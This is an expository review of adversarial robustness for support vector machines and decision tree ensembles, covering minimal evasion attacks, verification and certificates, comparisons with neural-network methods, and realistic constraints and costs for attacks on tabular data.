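# Adversarial robustness of support vector machines and decision tree ensembles: finding the nearest attack, certifying its absence, and comparison with neural networks

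## The models, and what attacks and certificates measure

Support vector machines (SVMs) and decision tree ensembles are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to assign a class to a new input. Both are still widely used alongside neural networks. Tree ensembles do especially well on tabular data, where each input is a row of measurements. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) singles out finance as a sector that relies on them.

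An adversarial example is a correctly classified input that someone has changed slightly, within permitted limits, so that the model assigns it a different class. The best-known cases come from neural networks that classify images, but other models are vulnerable too. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) found two standard kinds of tree ensemble extremely easy to fool on a handwritten-digit task. This weakness matters in practice because spammers, for example, will alter a few words in a message if that gets it past a filter.

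Nearly all the work on the robustness of these models aims to compute, exactly or approximately, how far an input must move before the model's decision changes. The answer depends on how the models compute their output.

### Support vector machines

Take two classes, −1 and +1. A linear SVM multiplies each feature of the input x by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

f(x) = w·x + b

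The class is the sign of f(x). Inputs with f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary, which is a straight line with two features and a hyperplane with more. Many hyperplanes may separate the training data. SVM training picks the one farthest from the closest training points, and this distance is called the margin.

A flat boundary is often too crude. A kernel SVM therefore scores an input by its similarity to training points:

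f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b

Here xᵢ is a whole training input (not a single feature), yᵢ is its class, αᵢ is a weight that training determines, and k is the kernel, the function that measures similarity. Most of the αᵢ come out as zero. The training points with nonzero weights are the support vectors, and the model needs only those. Three kernels cover most of the literature:

- linear: k(u, v) = u·v
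- polynomial: k(u, v) = (u·v + c)ᵈ
- Gaussian, also known as RBF: k(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²), where ‖u − v‖ is the straight-line distance

With the linear kernel, the sum reduces to w·x + b. The Gaussian kernel equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. A larger γ makes it fall faster.

*Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) includes a toy model small enough to evaluate by hand. It has two features, the kernel (u·v)², and support vectors (8, 7), (10, −4), (8, 1) and (9, −5). The products αᵢyᵢ are roughly 0.000536, −0.00378, −0.000923 and 0.00417, and b is about 3.33. (The paper's general formula subtracts b, while the one above adds it, so the constant has the opposite sign there.) For the input (5, 1), the dot products with the support vectors are 47, 46, 41 and 40. Multiplying their squares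 by the αᵢyᵢ and summing gives about −1.69. Adding b gives 1.64, which is positive, so the class is +1.

Some later results concern close relatives of the SVM. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also studies kernel ridge regression and kernel logistic regression, which use the same weighted sum of similarities but choose the weights by minimising a different loss. Once the model is trained, an attacker faces the same kind of formula.

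### Decision trees and ensembles

A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests to an input, such as "is feature 3 below 0.5?", and each result sends the input left or right. The path ends at a leaf, and the tree outputs the fixed number stored there.

The smallest case is a tree with a single split, or decision stump. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

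f(x) = w_l + w_r · 1[feature j ≥ t]

where the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not (they use the letter b for the threshold t). Put w_l = −1, w_r = 2 and t = 0.5. The output is then −1 for every value of the feature below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upwards. Moving the feature from 0.10 to 0.49 does nothing at all, and moving it from 0.49 to 0.50 flips the class. A plot of the output is a step: flat, then a jump, then flat again.

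A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. A random forest trains its trees separately, on randomly varied versions of the data, and averages their outputs. Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, each to reduce the errors left by the existing ones, and adds their outputs. If the class is the sign of the result, averaging and adding give the same decision, so most methods for one kind of ensemble carry over to the other.

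A sum of step functions is itself a step function, which makes attacks harder to find. Suppose one stump outputs −1 below 0.5 and +1 from there on, and a second stump on the same feature outputs −2 below 0.6 and +2 from there on. The total is −3 below 0.5, −1 between 0.5 and 0.6, and +3 from 0.6. An input at 0.45 has to move by 0.15 to change class. Crossing 0.5 raises the score from −3 to −1 but leaves the class unchanged. Small trial movements around 0.45 don't change the score at all, so they don't show which direction to move. Attacks on neural networks usually follow the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest, but Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) point out in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* that a tree ensemble has no useful gradient to follow.

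The same flatness has the advantage of reducing a search over infinitely many inputs to a search over a finite, if enormous, number of cases. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) gives an example with three trees that split on age, height and body mass index. Everybody under 40, shorter than 200 and with an index below 28 reaches the same three leaves and so receives the same score. An ensemble has finitely many such regions, and exact methods exploit the fact that they are box-shaped.

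Both families extend to more than two classes. A tree ensemble typically has a separate group of trees for each class and predicts the class with the highest total score. SVMs often combine two-class models, one for each pair of classes, by voting.

### The smallest change that alters the decision

Let δ be the change to an input x that the model classifies correctly. The minimal adversarial perturbation, r*, is the solution of

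r* = min ‖δ‖ subject to class(x + δ) ≠ class(x)

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. The problem goes by several names: Kantchelian and colleagues call it optimal evasion, and Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, speak of the minimum adversarial distortion. Researchers often add constraints, for instance that a pixel must stay between 0 and 1. Which constraints suit a real attacker is a separate problem.

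"Size" needs a definition too, and four are common. The table applies them to two possible changes to an input with two features.

| Distance | What it measures | Change (0.3, 0.4) | Change (0.6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| L2 | straight-line length of the change | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.6 |

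If both changes alter the decision and nothing smaller does, then (0.6, 0) is the nearest attack under L0 and L1, and (0.3, 0.4) is the nearest under L2 and L∞. A value of r* therefore means little unless the distance is also given. The nearest attack under L0 or L1 tends to be concentrated in a few features, while under L∞ it tends to spread many small changes over the whole input. L∞ is useless for comparing attacks on features that take only the values 0 and 1, because every change then has size 1.

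### Upper bounds, lower bounds and exact values

Solving for r* exactly can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the model, so much of the research settles for bounds.

An evasion attack, or attack for short, searches for an adversarial example against a trained model. If it finds one at distance 0.07, then r* is at most 0.07, which anybody can check by running the model on the altered input. A certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance. If a certificate for the same input holds to 0.03, then r* is greater than 0.03 and at most 0.07. A better attack or a stronger proof could narrow this range. An exact method computes r* itself.

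The gap can be large. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, ran all three kinds of method on a boosted ensemble that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. Averaged over 500 images, the attack's L∞ distance was 0.152, the exact value was 0.057 and the certified distance was 0.046. The attack alone would therefore have made the model seem more than two and a half times as robust as it was. The certificate understated robustness by about a fifth, which is the safer error, and took 0.6 seconds per image, compared with 23 for the exact method.

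For the same reason, a failed attack shows only that one search, with its particular starting point and running time, found nothing. Zhang and colleagues compared four attacks with the exact answer on a boosted digit classifier with 200 trees per class. The attacks' average L∞ perturbations were between 2.07 and 13.93 times the true minimum. With a budget of five times r*, the weakest attack would probably fail, even though a perturbation of size r* is enough.

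Attacks that follow gradients can also fail because of gradient masking, where a model has adversarial examples near the input but its gradient does not lead to them. Yadav and colleagues checked their kernel machines for this by adding an attack that queries only the model's outputs. For trees, a failed gradient attack is no evidence of robustness, because the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

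### What a verifier guarantees

A verifier is a program that tries to produce certificates. It takes an input and a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, and decides whether any change within ε alters the predicted class.

A sound verifier never certifies an input that an attacker can defeat, but it may return "unknown", which Ranzato and Zanella include in their definition as a third answer. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns either a proof or an adversarial example. Tjeng and colleagues note that under a time limit a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and leaves some inputs undecided, although a longer limit will settle more of them.

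Papers define "complete" differently. The definition just given follows *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), which requires a complete method to return a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, require only that a complete verifier confirm every property that is true. By that standard, an attack that reports "robust" whenever it finds nothing is complete, but it is also unsound, so its reports of robustness can't be relied on. Some certificates are probabilistic, meaning that they hold with high probability rather than with certainty. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) places randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input, in this group. From here on, "certificate" without a qualifier means a proof.

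Robustness proofs treat the model as computing with exact real numbers, but computers round. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for and found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims for a neural network. Szász and colleagues show that the order of additions and the number format can change the result. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double. Their demonstrations use neural networks, but the theoretical argument applies to any sum of constants, which is what a tree ensemble computes once the leaves are known. Rounding errors presumably matter only for inputs whose score is very close to zero, unless somebody has built the model to exploit them.

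### From yes-or-no answers to a distance

A verifier that handles one budget at a time can still use binary search to bound r*. For example, the input from before has a known attack at 0.07, and a sound but incomplete verifier can certify it up to 0.03.

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 0.07. No sound verifier can certify 0.07.
2. Test the midpoint, 0.035. The verifier returns "unknown", so the upper end moves down to 0.035.
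3. Test 0.0175. The verifier certifies it, so the lower end moves up to 0.0175.
4. Test 0.02625, which also succeeds, then 0.030625, which does not, and continue.

Each test halves the interval, and ten tests shrink it to less than 0.0001. Chen and colleagues use ten steps in their experiments. The lower end is a valid certificate at every stage. The upper end is not a bound on r* in this example, because "unknown" at 0.035 does not show whether an attack exists there. With a complete verifier, each failure to certify would come with an adversarial example, and the two ends would converge to r*.

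Yadav and colleagues run the same search with an attack in place of the verifier to estimate how far individual images lie from the decision boundary. The result is the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded, which is an upper bound on r*.

### Robust accuracy

One can summarize robustness over a test set by averaging r* or by fixing a budget ε and measuring robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within ε. Inputs that the model misclassifies without any change count as failures, because zero change is within the budget. Attacks overestimate robust accuracy because they miss some adversarial examples, and certificates underestimate it because they fail to prove that some robust inputs are robust.

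Andriushchenko and Hein report that their ordinarily trained boosted trees classified 96.6% of the test inputs correctly on cod-rna, a tabular dataset. With an L∞ budget of 0.025, the exact robust accuracy was 62.4%. A fast certificate guaranteed a robust accuracy of only 52.9%, so nearly a tenth of the test inputs were safe but not certified. Tjeng and colleagues left no test image undecided for one neural network that classifies MNIST digits. At an L∞ budget of 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images and certified all the rest.

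Published robustness percentages do not always measure the same thing. When Ranzato and Zanella call an SVM provably q% robust, they mean that for q% of the test inputs the verifier proved that the predicted class stays constant throughout the permitted region, whether or not that class is correct. A misclassified input therefore raises their percentage but lowers robust accuracy if the verifier proves that its class stays constant.

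## Why these models received less robustness work than neural networks

Many papers date adversarial examples from 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues published their attacks on image-classifying neural networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) calls this the main misconception about the field and traces the field's origins to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Lowd and Meek, defeated linear spam filters. The linear SVM belongs to the same family as those filters, so it is too broad to say that researchers neglected SVMs and trees. Some kinds of robustness work did come late, but which kinds differed between the two models.

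### Early attacks on spam filters and SVMs

A linear spam filter gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. Suppose a message scores 1.2, where a positive score means spam, and the word "meeting" has a weight of −1.5. Adding that word lowers the score to −0.3, and the message gets through. Early attackers used this method, misspelling words that signalled spam or inserting innocent ones, starting with those that had the largest weights. The defence, also simple, was to make the weights more even. If no word had a weight larger than 0.5 in either direction, the spammer would need at least three changes to bring a score of 1.2 below zero. According to Biggio and Roli, researchers were already proposing this defence before 2010.

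Some researchers then hoped that nonlinear models would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, and their most aggressive strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the kernel's complicated transformation protected the model. Biggio and Roli replied that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this SVM.

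Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked both SVMs and neural networks by following the gradient of the classifier's score, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013, posted online in 2017). Earlier evasion work had covered only linear classifiers and others with similarly simple decision regions, as *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

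SVMs were also early targets of poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data instead of the input. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov trained linear SVMs on 100 handwritten digits. In their example runs, adding one carefully chosen training point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

### What came late

For SVMs, the neglected problem was certification. Ranzato and Zanella wrote in 2019 that they knew of no formal, automatic method for certifying an SVM's robustness. The linear two-class case hardly needs one, since a formula gives an input's distance to the hyperplane. In November 2026, Yadav and colleagues still described the robustness of kernel machines as having received little attention, though they cite earlier studies, including a theoretical robustness result for SVMs without experiments.

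Attacks on tree ensembles came late. Kantchelian and colleagues knew of only one earlier paper on evading them, which used a genetic algorithm to disguise malicious PDFs. Exact verification, however, was available by 2015, when Kantchelian and colleagues published a method that computes r* exactly and therefore also proves that no closer attack exists. Tjeng and colleagues published a comparable method for neural networks two years later. Tree ensembles still lacked a certification method fast enough for large models, which Chen and colleagues set out to supply in 2019.

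Publication counts show a gap in the same direction, but they are a poor measure of it. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues searched four databases, followed up citations, and found 53 papers that introduced new attacks on models for tabular data, with a peak in 2021. By comparison, *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) mentions the researcher Nicholas Carlini's list of more than 1,000 articles on adversarial machine learning as a whole.

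These figures are not directly comparable, because Carlini's list is unfiltered, while Dyrmishi and colleagues left out papers on defences and papers that reused known attacks. The earliest paper they counted dates from 2018, so their count misses the earlier work on spam and PDF files, probably because their search required the phrase "tabular data". Neither source counts papers by model family. The statements of Kantchelian, Ranzato, Yadav and their co-authors are better evidence for the lag, although authors have some incentive to describe their subject as neglected.

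### How researchers attack and verify neural networks

Several proposed explanations for the lag involve methods that work for neural networks but fail for other models. Judging these explanations requires understanding how the methods work, which a very small network is enough to show.

Many networks consist of ReLU units. Such a unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two units:

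h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
f = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

The class is the sign of f. For the input (0.5, 0), both units output 0.5, so f = 1.5 and the class is +1.

Projected gradient descent is the standard attack when the attacker knows the model. Here it uses an L∞ budget of 0.8 and a step size of 0.3.

1. Compute the gradient at the current input. Here f falls by 2 for each unit that x₁ rises, and small changes to x₂ have no effect.
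2. Move each feature by one step in the direction that lowers f. This takes x₁ to 0.8, where f = 0.9.
3. If a feature has moved by more than the budget, put it back at the limit. (This is the projection.)
4. Repeat. The next step takes x₁ to 1.1, where f = 0.3. The one after would take it to 1.4, but the limit is 1.3. There f = −0.1, and the attack has succeeded.

With a budget of 0.7, the attack gets stuck at x₁ = 1.2, where f = 0.1. On a larger network, the search might have stopped at a poor local minimum, so researchers repeat it from many random starting points. One verification benchmark used 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points to exclude inputs that were easy to attack.

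**Bound propagation** tries to prove that no attack within the budget succeeds, which the failed attack only suggests. With the budget at 0.7, x₁ lies between −0.2 and 1.2, and x₂ between −0.7 and 0.7. Both weighted sums therefore lie between −0.9 and 1.9, so neither unit can output more than 1.9, and f is at least 2.5 − 3.8 = −1.3. Since this bound is negative, the result is "unknown". The bound is loose because h₁ and h₂ cannot both be 1.9 at once, since h₁ reaches 1.9 only when x₂ = 0.7, and h₂ only when x₂ = −0.7.

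Bounding each ReLU with a straight line preserves such dependencies. Between z = −0.9 and z = 1.9, the ReLU curve never rises above the line (1.9/2.8)(z + 0.9). Adding the lines for the two units cancels x₂, so h₁ + h₂ is at most (1.9/2.8)(2x₁ + 1.8). This bound is largest at 2.85, so f is at least −0.35, which is much closer but still not a proof. With a budget of 0.5, the same calculation gives a certificate, because the lower bound is 0.25, compared with −0.5 from plain intervals.

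**Branch and bound** splits an undecided problem into cases and bounds each one separately. For the budget of 0.7:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and f is at least 2.5 − 1.9 = 0.6.
- If x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and f is again at least 0.6.
- If both sums are positive, then f = 2.5 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.1.

Every case is positive, so no attack exists within 0.7. The exact r* is 0.75. A network with thousands of units has far too many cases to list, and a good verifier splits only where its bounds are inconclusive.

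**Mixed-integer linear programming** (MILP) hands the splitting to a general-purpose solver. A MILP is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU unit, Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that is either 0 or 1. If z lies between −0.9 and 1.9, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 1.9a, h ≤ z + 0.9(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 forces h to be 0, and a = 1 forces h to equal z. The solver then minimises f over all permitted inputs and finds a minimum of exactly 0.1. The bounds −0.9 and 1.9 come from bound propagation, and tighter bounds make the problem easier to solve.

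### What carries over to SVMs and trees

| Method | Kernel SVM | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | Works directly for the polynomial and Gaussian kernels, whose gradients have simple formulas | Fails, because the gradient is zero almost everywhere |
| Bound propagation | Works, since intervals can pass through the kernel formula | Needs bounds designed for steps |
| Branch and bound | Works by dividing up the input region | Works by splitting at the trees' thresholds |
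| MILP | Does not fit the polynomial and Gaussian kernels, which are not linear | Works exactly, with a 0–1 variable for each distinct threshold test |

The best-documented reason that attacks on trees came later is that trees have zero gradient. In their 2013 attack, Biggio and colleagues assumed that the model's score was differentiable almost everywhere and smooth enough for the attack to follow its gradient, and left other models to future work. Kantchelian and colleagues later observed that the many papers on gradient attacks had no counterpart for non-differentiable models.

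But this explanation has weakened over time. An attacker can train a smooth substitute model, attack the substitute, and try the resulting adversarial examples on the trees. Chen and colleagues also note that some attacks developed for neural networks need only the predicted class, so they run on tree ensembles unchanged. Of the 61 attacks on tabular models that Dyrmishi and colleagues collected, 23 use no gradients and 19 rely on them.

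Certification of large ensembles was also delayed because the efficient verifiers for neural networks do not apply directly to step functions. Chen and colleagues explain that these verifiers mostly rely on relaxing continuous activation functions, as the straight line above does for the ReLU. A step from 0 to 1 at a threshold t can also be bounded from above, by the straight line that rises from 0 at the lower end of the interval to 1 at t. But someone has to work out such bounds, make them tight enough for hundreds of trees and write the software.

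Network verifiers still have trouble with abrupt switches. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark based on learned indexes, which are models that locate records in a database. The original design arranges several networks in a tree, and the first network's prediction selects the next. The benchmark's proposers found this switch inconvenient or impossible to verify, so they trained a single larger network instead.

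Neither obstacle exists for SVMs. Their common kernels are smooth, and Ranzato and Zanella adapted a verification approach already developed for neural networks. If suitable methods were available and nobody had applied them to SVMs, lack of interest seems a more likely reason for the shortage of work than technical difficulty, though no author cited here has tested this inference.

Tree ensembles are no harder to verify than ReLU networks in the worst case. Exact verification is NP-complete for both, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Both can also be slow to verify in practice. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, growing exponentially with the size of the model. For neural networks, Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers whose training was intended to make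 certification possible. A leading verifier still exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds per query on 2,994 of 60,000 queries about them.

### Benchmarks, tools and a yearly competition

A small change to every pixel usually leaves a picture looking the same, so image researchers could adopt L∞ or L2 distance as a default measure of attack size. Tabular data have no such default. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing "employed" to "unemployed" in a loan application. This alters only one feature, but it also changes the applicant's risk, so a different prediction may be correct.

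*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that most methods and benchmarks still focus on images and that tabular models have historically received less attention. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) hypothesize that the lack of benchmarks partly caused the lack of research. The causation could also run the other way, since a subject with few researchers will have few benchmarks.

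Suitable data was scarce. After an extensive review, Simonetto and colleagues found only five public datasets that came from a real application and had two classes and known relationships between the features. Their benchmark covers more than 200 neural networks and no tree ensembles, even though they say that random forests and XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program, often do better than neural networks on tabular data.

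Another weakness of the image explanation is that trees and SVMs can classify small images too. Much of the work on their robustness has used the same handwritten digits as neural-network research. Unsuitable distance measures may explain why there were few realistic studies of tabular models, but not why nobody had certified an SVM on digits before 2019.

Neural networks also gained shared software, including attack libraries. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) cites one such library, Foolbox Native, which targets models written in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, three frameworks used mainly for neural networks.

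The clearest case is the yearly neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, which began in 2020. Entrants receive networks and questions about them in standard file formats, and the organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 results list thirteen tools.

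The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, and adds MILP for smaller networks. On the main set of benchmarks, it produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, with one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another leading tool, NeuralSAT, had 94 such answers. Public testing is useful because a verifier that is sound in theory may still have bugs that cause such errors.

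The competition's effect on work on other models is inferred. It started after authors had noted the gaps in 2015 and 2019, so it cannot have caused them. It may have widened them since, by giving neural network researchers ready-made problems and competitors. Building a verifier may be getting easier. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, is "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote the code under human direction. If the same approach works for trees and SVMs, the shortage of tools will matter less.

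### The cost of kernels and the pull of neural networks

Kernel methods have a scaling problem that trees do not share. With 60,000 training images, there are 3.6 billion pairwise similarities, which take up about 29 gigabytes if the training program stores them all at eight bytes each. Prediction also takes a lot of computation, because the model compares each input with every support vector and sums the weighted results. A verifier has to analyze the same sum. Ranzato and Zanella point out that the number of support vectors depends on the size of the training set, which can easily reach tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. Yadav and colleagues discuss random features, an approximation that makes the computation per prediction independent of the size of the training set.

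These computational demands are well documented, and they probably kept SVMs out of the large image benchmarks where much of the robustness research took place. They do not explain the lack of work at smaller scales well, since Yadav and colleagues tested kernel machines on five image datasets and three tabular ones.

The simplest cause may be that the surprising discovery was made in neural networks. Biggio and Roli recount that Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what image networks had learned. They expected that only visible changes to a picture would change a network's answer, but found that nearly invisible ones were enough. The discovery drew in computer-vision researchers as well as security specialists, and some of them reinvented methods that already existed for other models, including attacks with projected gradients. Biggio and Roli were well placed to describe this,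 but they had done much of the earlier work and had an interest in seeing it recognised. Dyrmishi and colleagues suspect that a similar shift happened after 2021, when interest in generative AI may have drawn researchers away from tabular models.

### Where SVMs and trees are still in use

Recent evidence shows that tree ensembles are still in use. Naik and colleagues and *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* both point to their use in finance, and the latter's applications include credit risk, fraud detection, money-laundering checks and insurance underwriting. However, tree ensembles no longer have a secure lead over neural networks on tabular data. In the five applications that Simonetto and colleagues studied, neural networks built for tabular data performed about as well as XGBoost.

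The evidence that SVMs are used in practice is older and more limited. In 2019, Ranzato and Zanella listed image classification, malware detection, intrusion detection and spam filtering as applications, but didn't say how many working systems used SVMs. Interest in kernel methods more broadly has revived since then, which Yadav and colleagues attribute to results showing that kernel machines approximate neural networks under certain conditions. They also report that recursive feature machines, a newer kind of kernel machine that learns how much weight to give different features and their combinations, are among the best available methods for some tabular tasks.

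## Deciding what the attacker may change

Every attack and certificate assumes a set of permitted changes. If that set is wrong, even an exact computation is of little use. An evaluation should therefore start by describing which features the attacker can alter, how far, in which direction and at what cost.

### What one ε means for different features

Suppose a lender rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1. If incomes range from 0 to 200,000, an L∞ budget of 0.05 allows a change of up to 10,000. If ages range from 18 to 98, it allows a change of up to four years. It allows no change to a yes/no feature such as homeownership, because the only valid values are 0 and 1. An SVM would still accept 0.05 as an input, and its score would shift, even though no real applicant could have that value.

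One extreme record can change the budget. If the training data include an income of 2,000,000, the same 0.05 allows a change of 100,000. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes the scale less sensitive to outliers but the budget harder to interpret.

Rescaling a feature barely affects what a decision tree learns, because the thresholds scale with the feature. Rescaling can therefore change a tree ensemble's reported r* without changing any of its predictions. In a Gaussian SVM, rescaling also changes the similarities between inputs, which changes the model itself.

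### Choosing a distance

L∞ suits small errors that can affect every feature at once, such as sensor noise. L0 suits an attacker who can make a few edits of any size, for example by forging one payslip. If some features are harder to change than others, a weighted L1 distance can add up the changes and give the harder ones more weight. L2 is harder to justify for tabular data. Simonetto and colleagues used it because it was well established, and noted that nobody had compared the proposed alternatives with one another or with human judgement.

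A certificate for one distance may give little protection under another. With 100 features, an L2 certificate of 0.5 guarantees only 0.05 under L∞, because changing every feature by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of 0.5. An L∞ certificate of 0.05 does not cover a forged payslip that changes income by half its range. Making a model more robust under one distance can even make it less robust under others.

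### Rules that a changed record must obey

Counts must stay whole numbers. A category such as the purpose of a loan is usually one-hot encoded, with a separate 0–1 column for each option and exactly one column set to 1. The attacker can't change some features, such as a credit bureau's score. Others can change in only one direction. For example, an applicant can add credit enquiries by applying to other lenders but can't erase old ones.

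Fixed features make a tree ensemble easier to analyse. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) remove every branch that the fixed values rule out. If an applicant's age is fixed at 55, the test "age below 50" always fails, so the branch for younger people can be removed. Any adversarial example for the smaller ensemble also works on the full one. If the attacker cannot change the fixed features, proving that the smaller ensemble has no adversarial examples is enough for the evaluation.

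Dependencies between features are harder to handle. In the Lending Club loan data, which Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) used in *FraudBench*, the monthly instalment must satisfy

instalment = A·r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

where A is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months costs 332.14 a month. If an attack lowers the amount to 9,500, the instalment must fall to 315.54, or a simple check will expose the record.

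Running an ordinary attack and discarding the invalid records afterwards can make a model look much safer than it is. Zeng and colleagues tested a neural network on the loan data with an L∞ budget of 0.1. Filtering left an average of 3.7 valid records with a changed prediction. When the attack recalculated the instalment after every step, the number rose to 2,071.0. It rose further to 2,832.3 when the attack could alter only the features a borrower controls.

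The more restricted attacker did better because the freer attack changed about as many predictions, but more than a quarter of its records broke some other rule. Freezing features helps only if the model relies on those features. On a dataset of online payments, restricting the attacker cut the valid attacks from 93.7 to 4.3.

The budget also apparently kept the rule-respecting attacks from ever changing a category. A one-hot column holds 0 or 1, and a budget of 0.1 can move it only as far as 0.1 or 0.9, so restoring the largest value to 1 brings back the original category. These attacks also needed gradients, so the tree ensembles were tested only with unconstrained and filtered attacks.

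Simonetto and colleagues found a similar problem with attacks that ignore the rules. Among neural networks with standard training, robustness to these attacks was unrelated to robustness to attacks that obeyed the rules. In their version of the loan data, the attacker can't change 19 features that only the lender controls and must preserve about ten relationships between features. In their phishing data, the hostname can't be longer than the web address that contains it.

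*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* introduces AURORA, a tool that gives less weight to implausible adversarial examples. Its distance threshold is generous, however, because it allows 2 units for each categorical feature, enough to switch every category, plus the median of each numerical feature. With three categorical features and two numerical ones whose medians are 0.4 and 0.3, the threshold is 6.7. An example that switches all three categories and moves both numbers by 0.4 has a distance of about 6.57, so it still counts in full.

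Many attacks enforce only some of the rules. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 38 respected feature types, ranges or encodings, and 33 considered which features the attacker could change. Only 13 did both and also covered the relationships between features.

### What changes cost

For tabular data, what a change costs the attacker matters more than whether it is visible. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue for modelling both the attacker's costs and the value of a successful attack. A fraudster, for example, has no reason to spend more on disguising a transaction than the transaction is worth.

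*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) assigns each feature one cost for increases and another for decreases. Its case study is a detector of spam links on Twitter with 25 features. Using fewer hashtags costs a spammer almost nothing. Spreading each landing page over fewer internet addresses is also cheap, but using more is expensive because the spammer has to rent more servers from hosts that tolerate abuse.

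They sort the costs into four levels and turn them into a permitted interval for each feature,

from xⱼ − lⱼ to xⱼ + hⱼ

where lⱼ and hⱼ are the largest decrease and increase. In one version, with features scaled from 0 to 1, a change of negligible cost can be as large as 0.12, a low-cost change 0.06 and a medium-cost change 0.03. High-cost changes are impossible. These intervals form a box, as the leaves of a tree do, so they fit naturally into tree verification.

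To measure robustness, the researchers computed the successful attack with the smallest weighted change. In the same version, each unit of change has a weight of 1, 2 or 4 at the three permitted levels. Moving one feature by 0.05 at the negligible level and another by 0.02 at the medium level therefore gives a total of 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13.

Training with this cost model raised the average cost of evasion from 0.010 to 0.106, but it lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 96.5% and raised the false positive rate from 0.9% to 4.1%. Two models trained with a single ε for all features had higher average evasion costs, 0.133 and 0.156, but their false positive rates were 7.3% and 12.0%. The cost model therefore gave a better compromise between resistance and false positives. The researchers estimated the costs themselves and used the same estimates for training and testing.

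### CaFA: an attack with costs and rules

Ranking every feature by hand takes expert knowledge. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) automates much of this work for neural networks that classify tabular data.

1. Search the training data for combinations of values that almost never occur together, and keep the most useful of these as rules.
2. Follow the gradient, scaling each step to the feature's range. Round counts to whole numbers, and switch categories outright instead of mixing them. By default, no numerical feature may move by more than a thirtieth of its range, which for the incomes above is about 6,667.
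3. Freeze the changed feature that contributes least to the attack and try again. Repeat this to reduce the number of changes.
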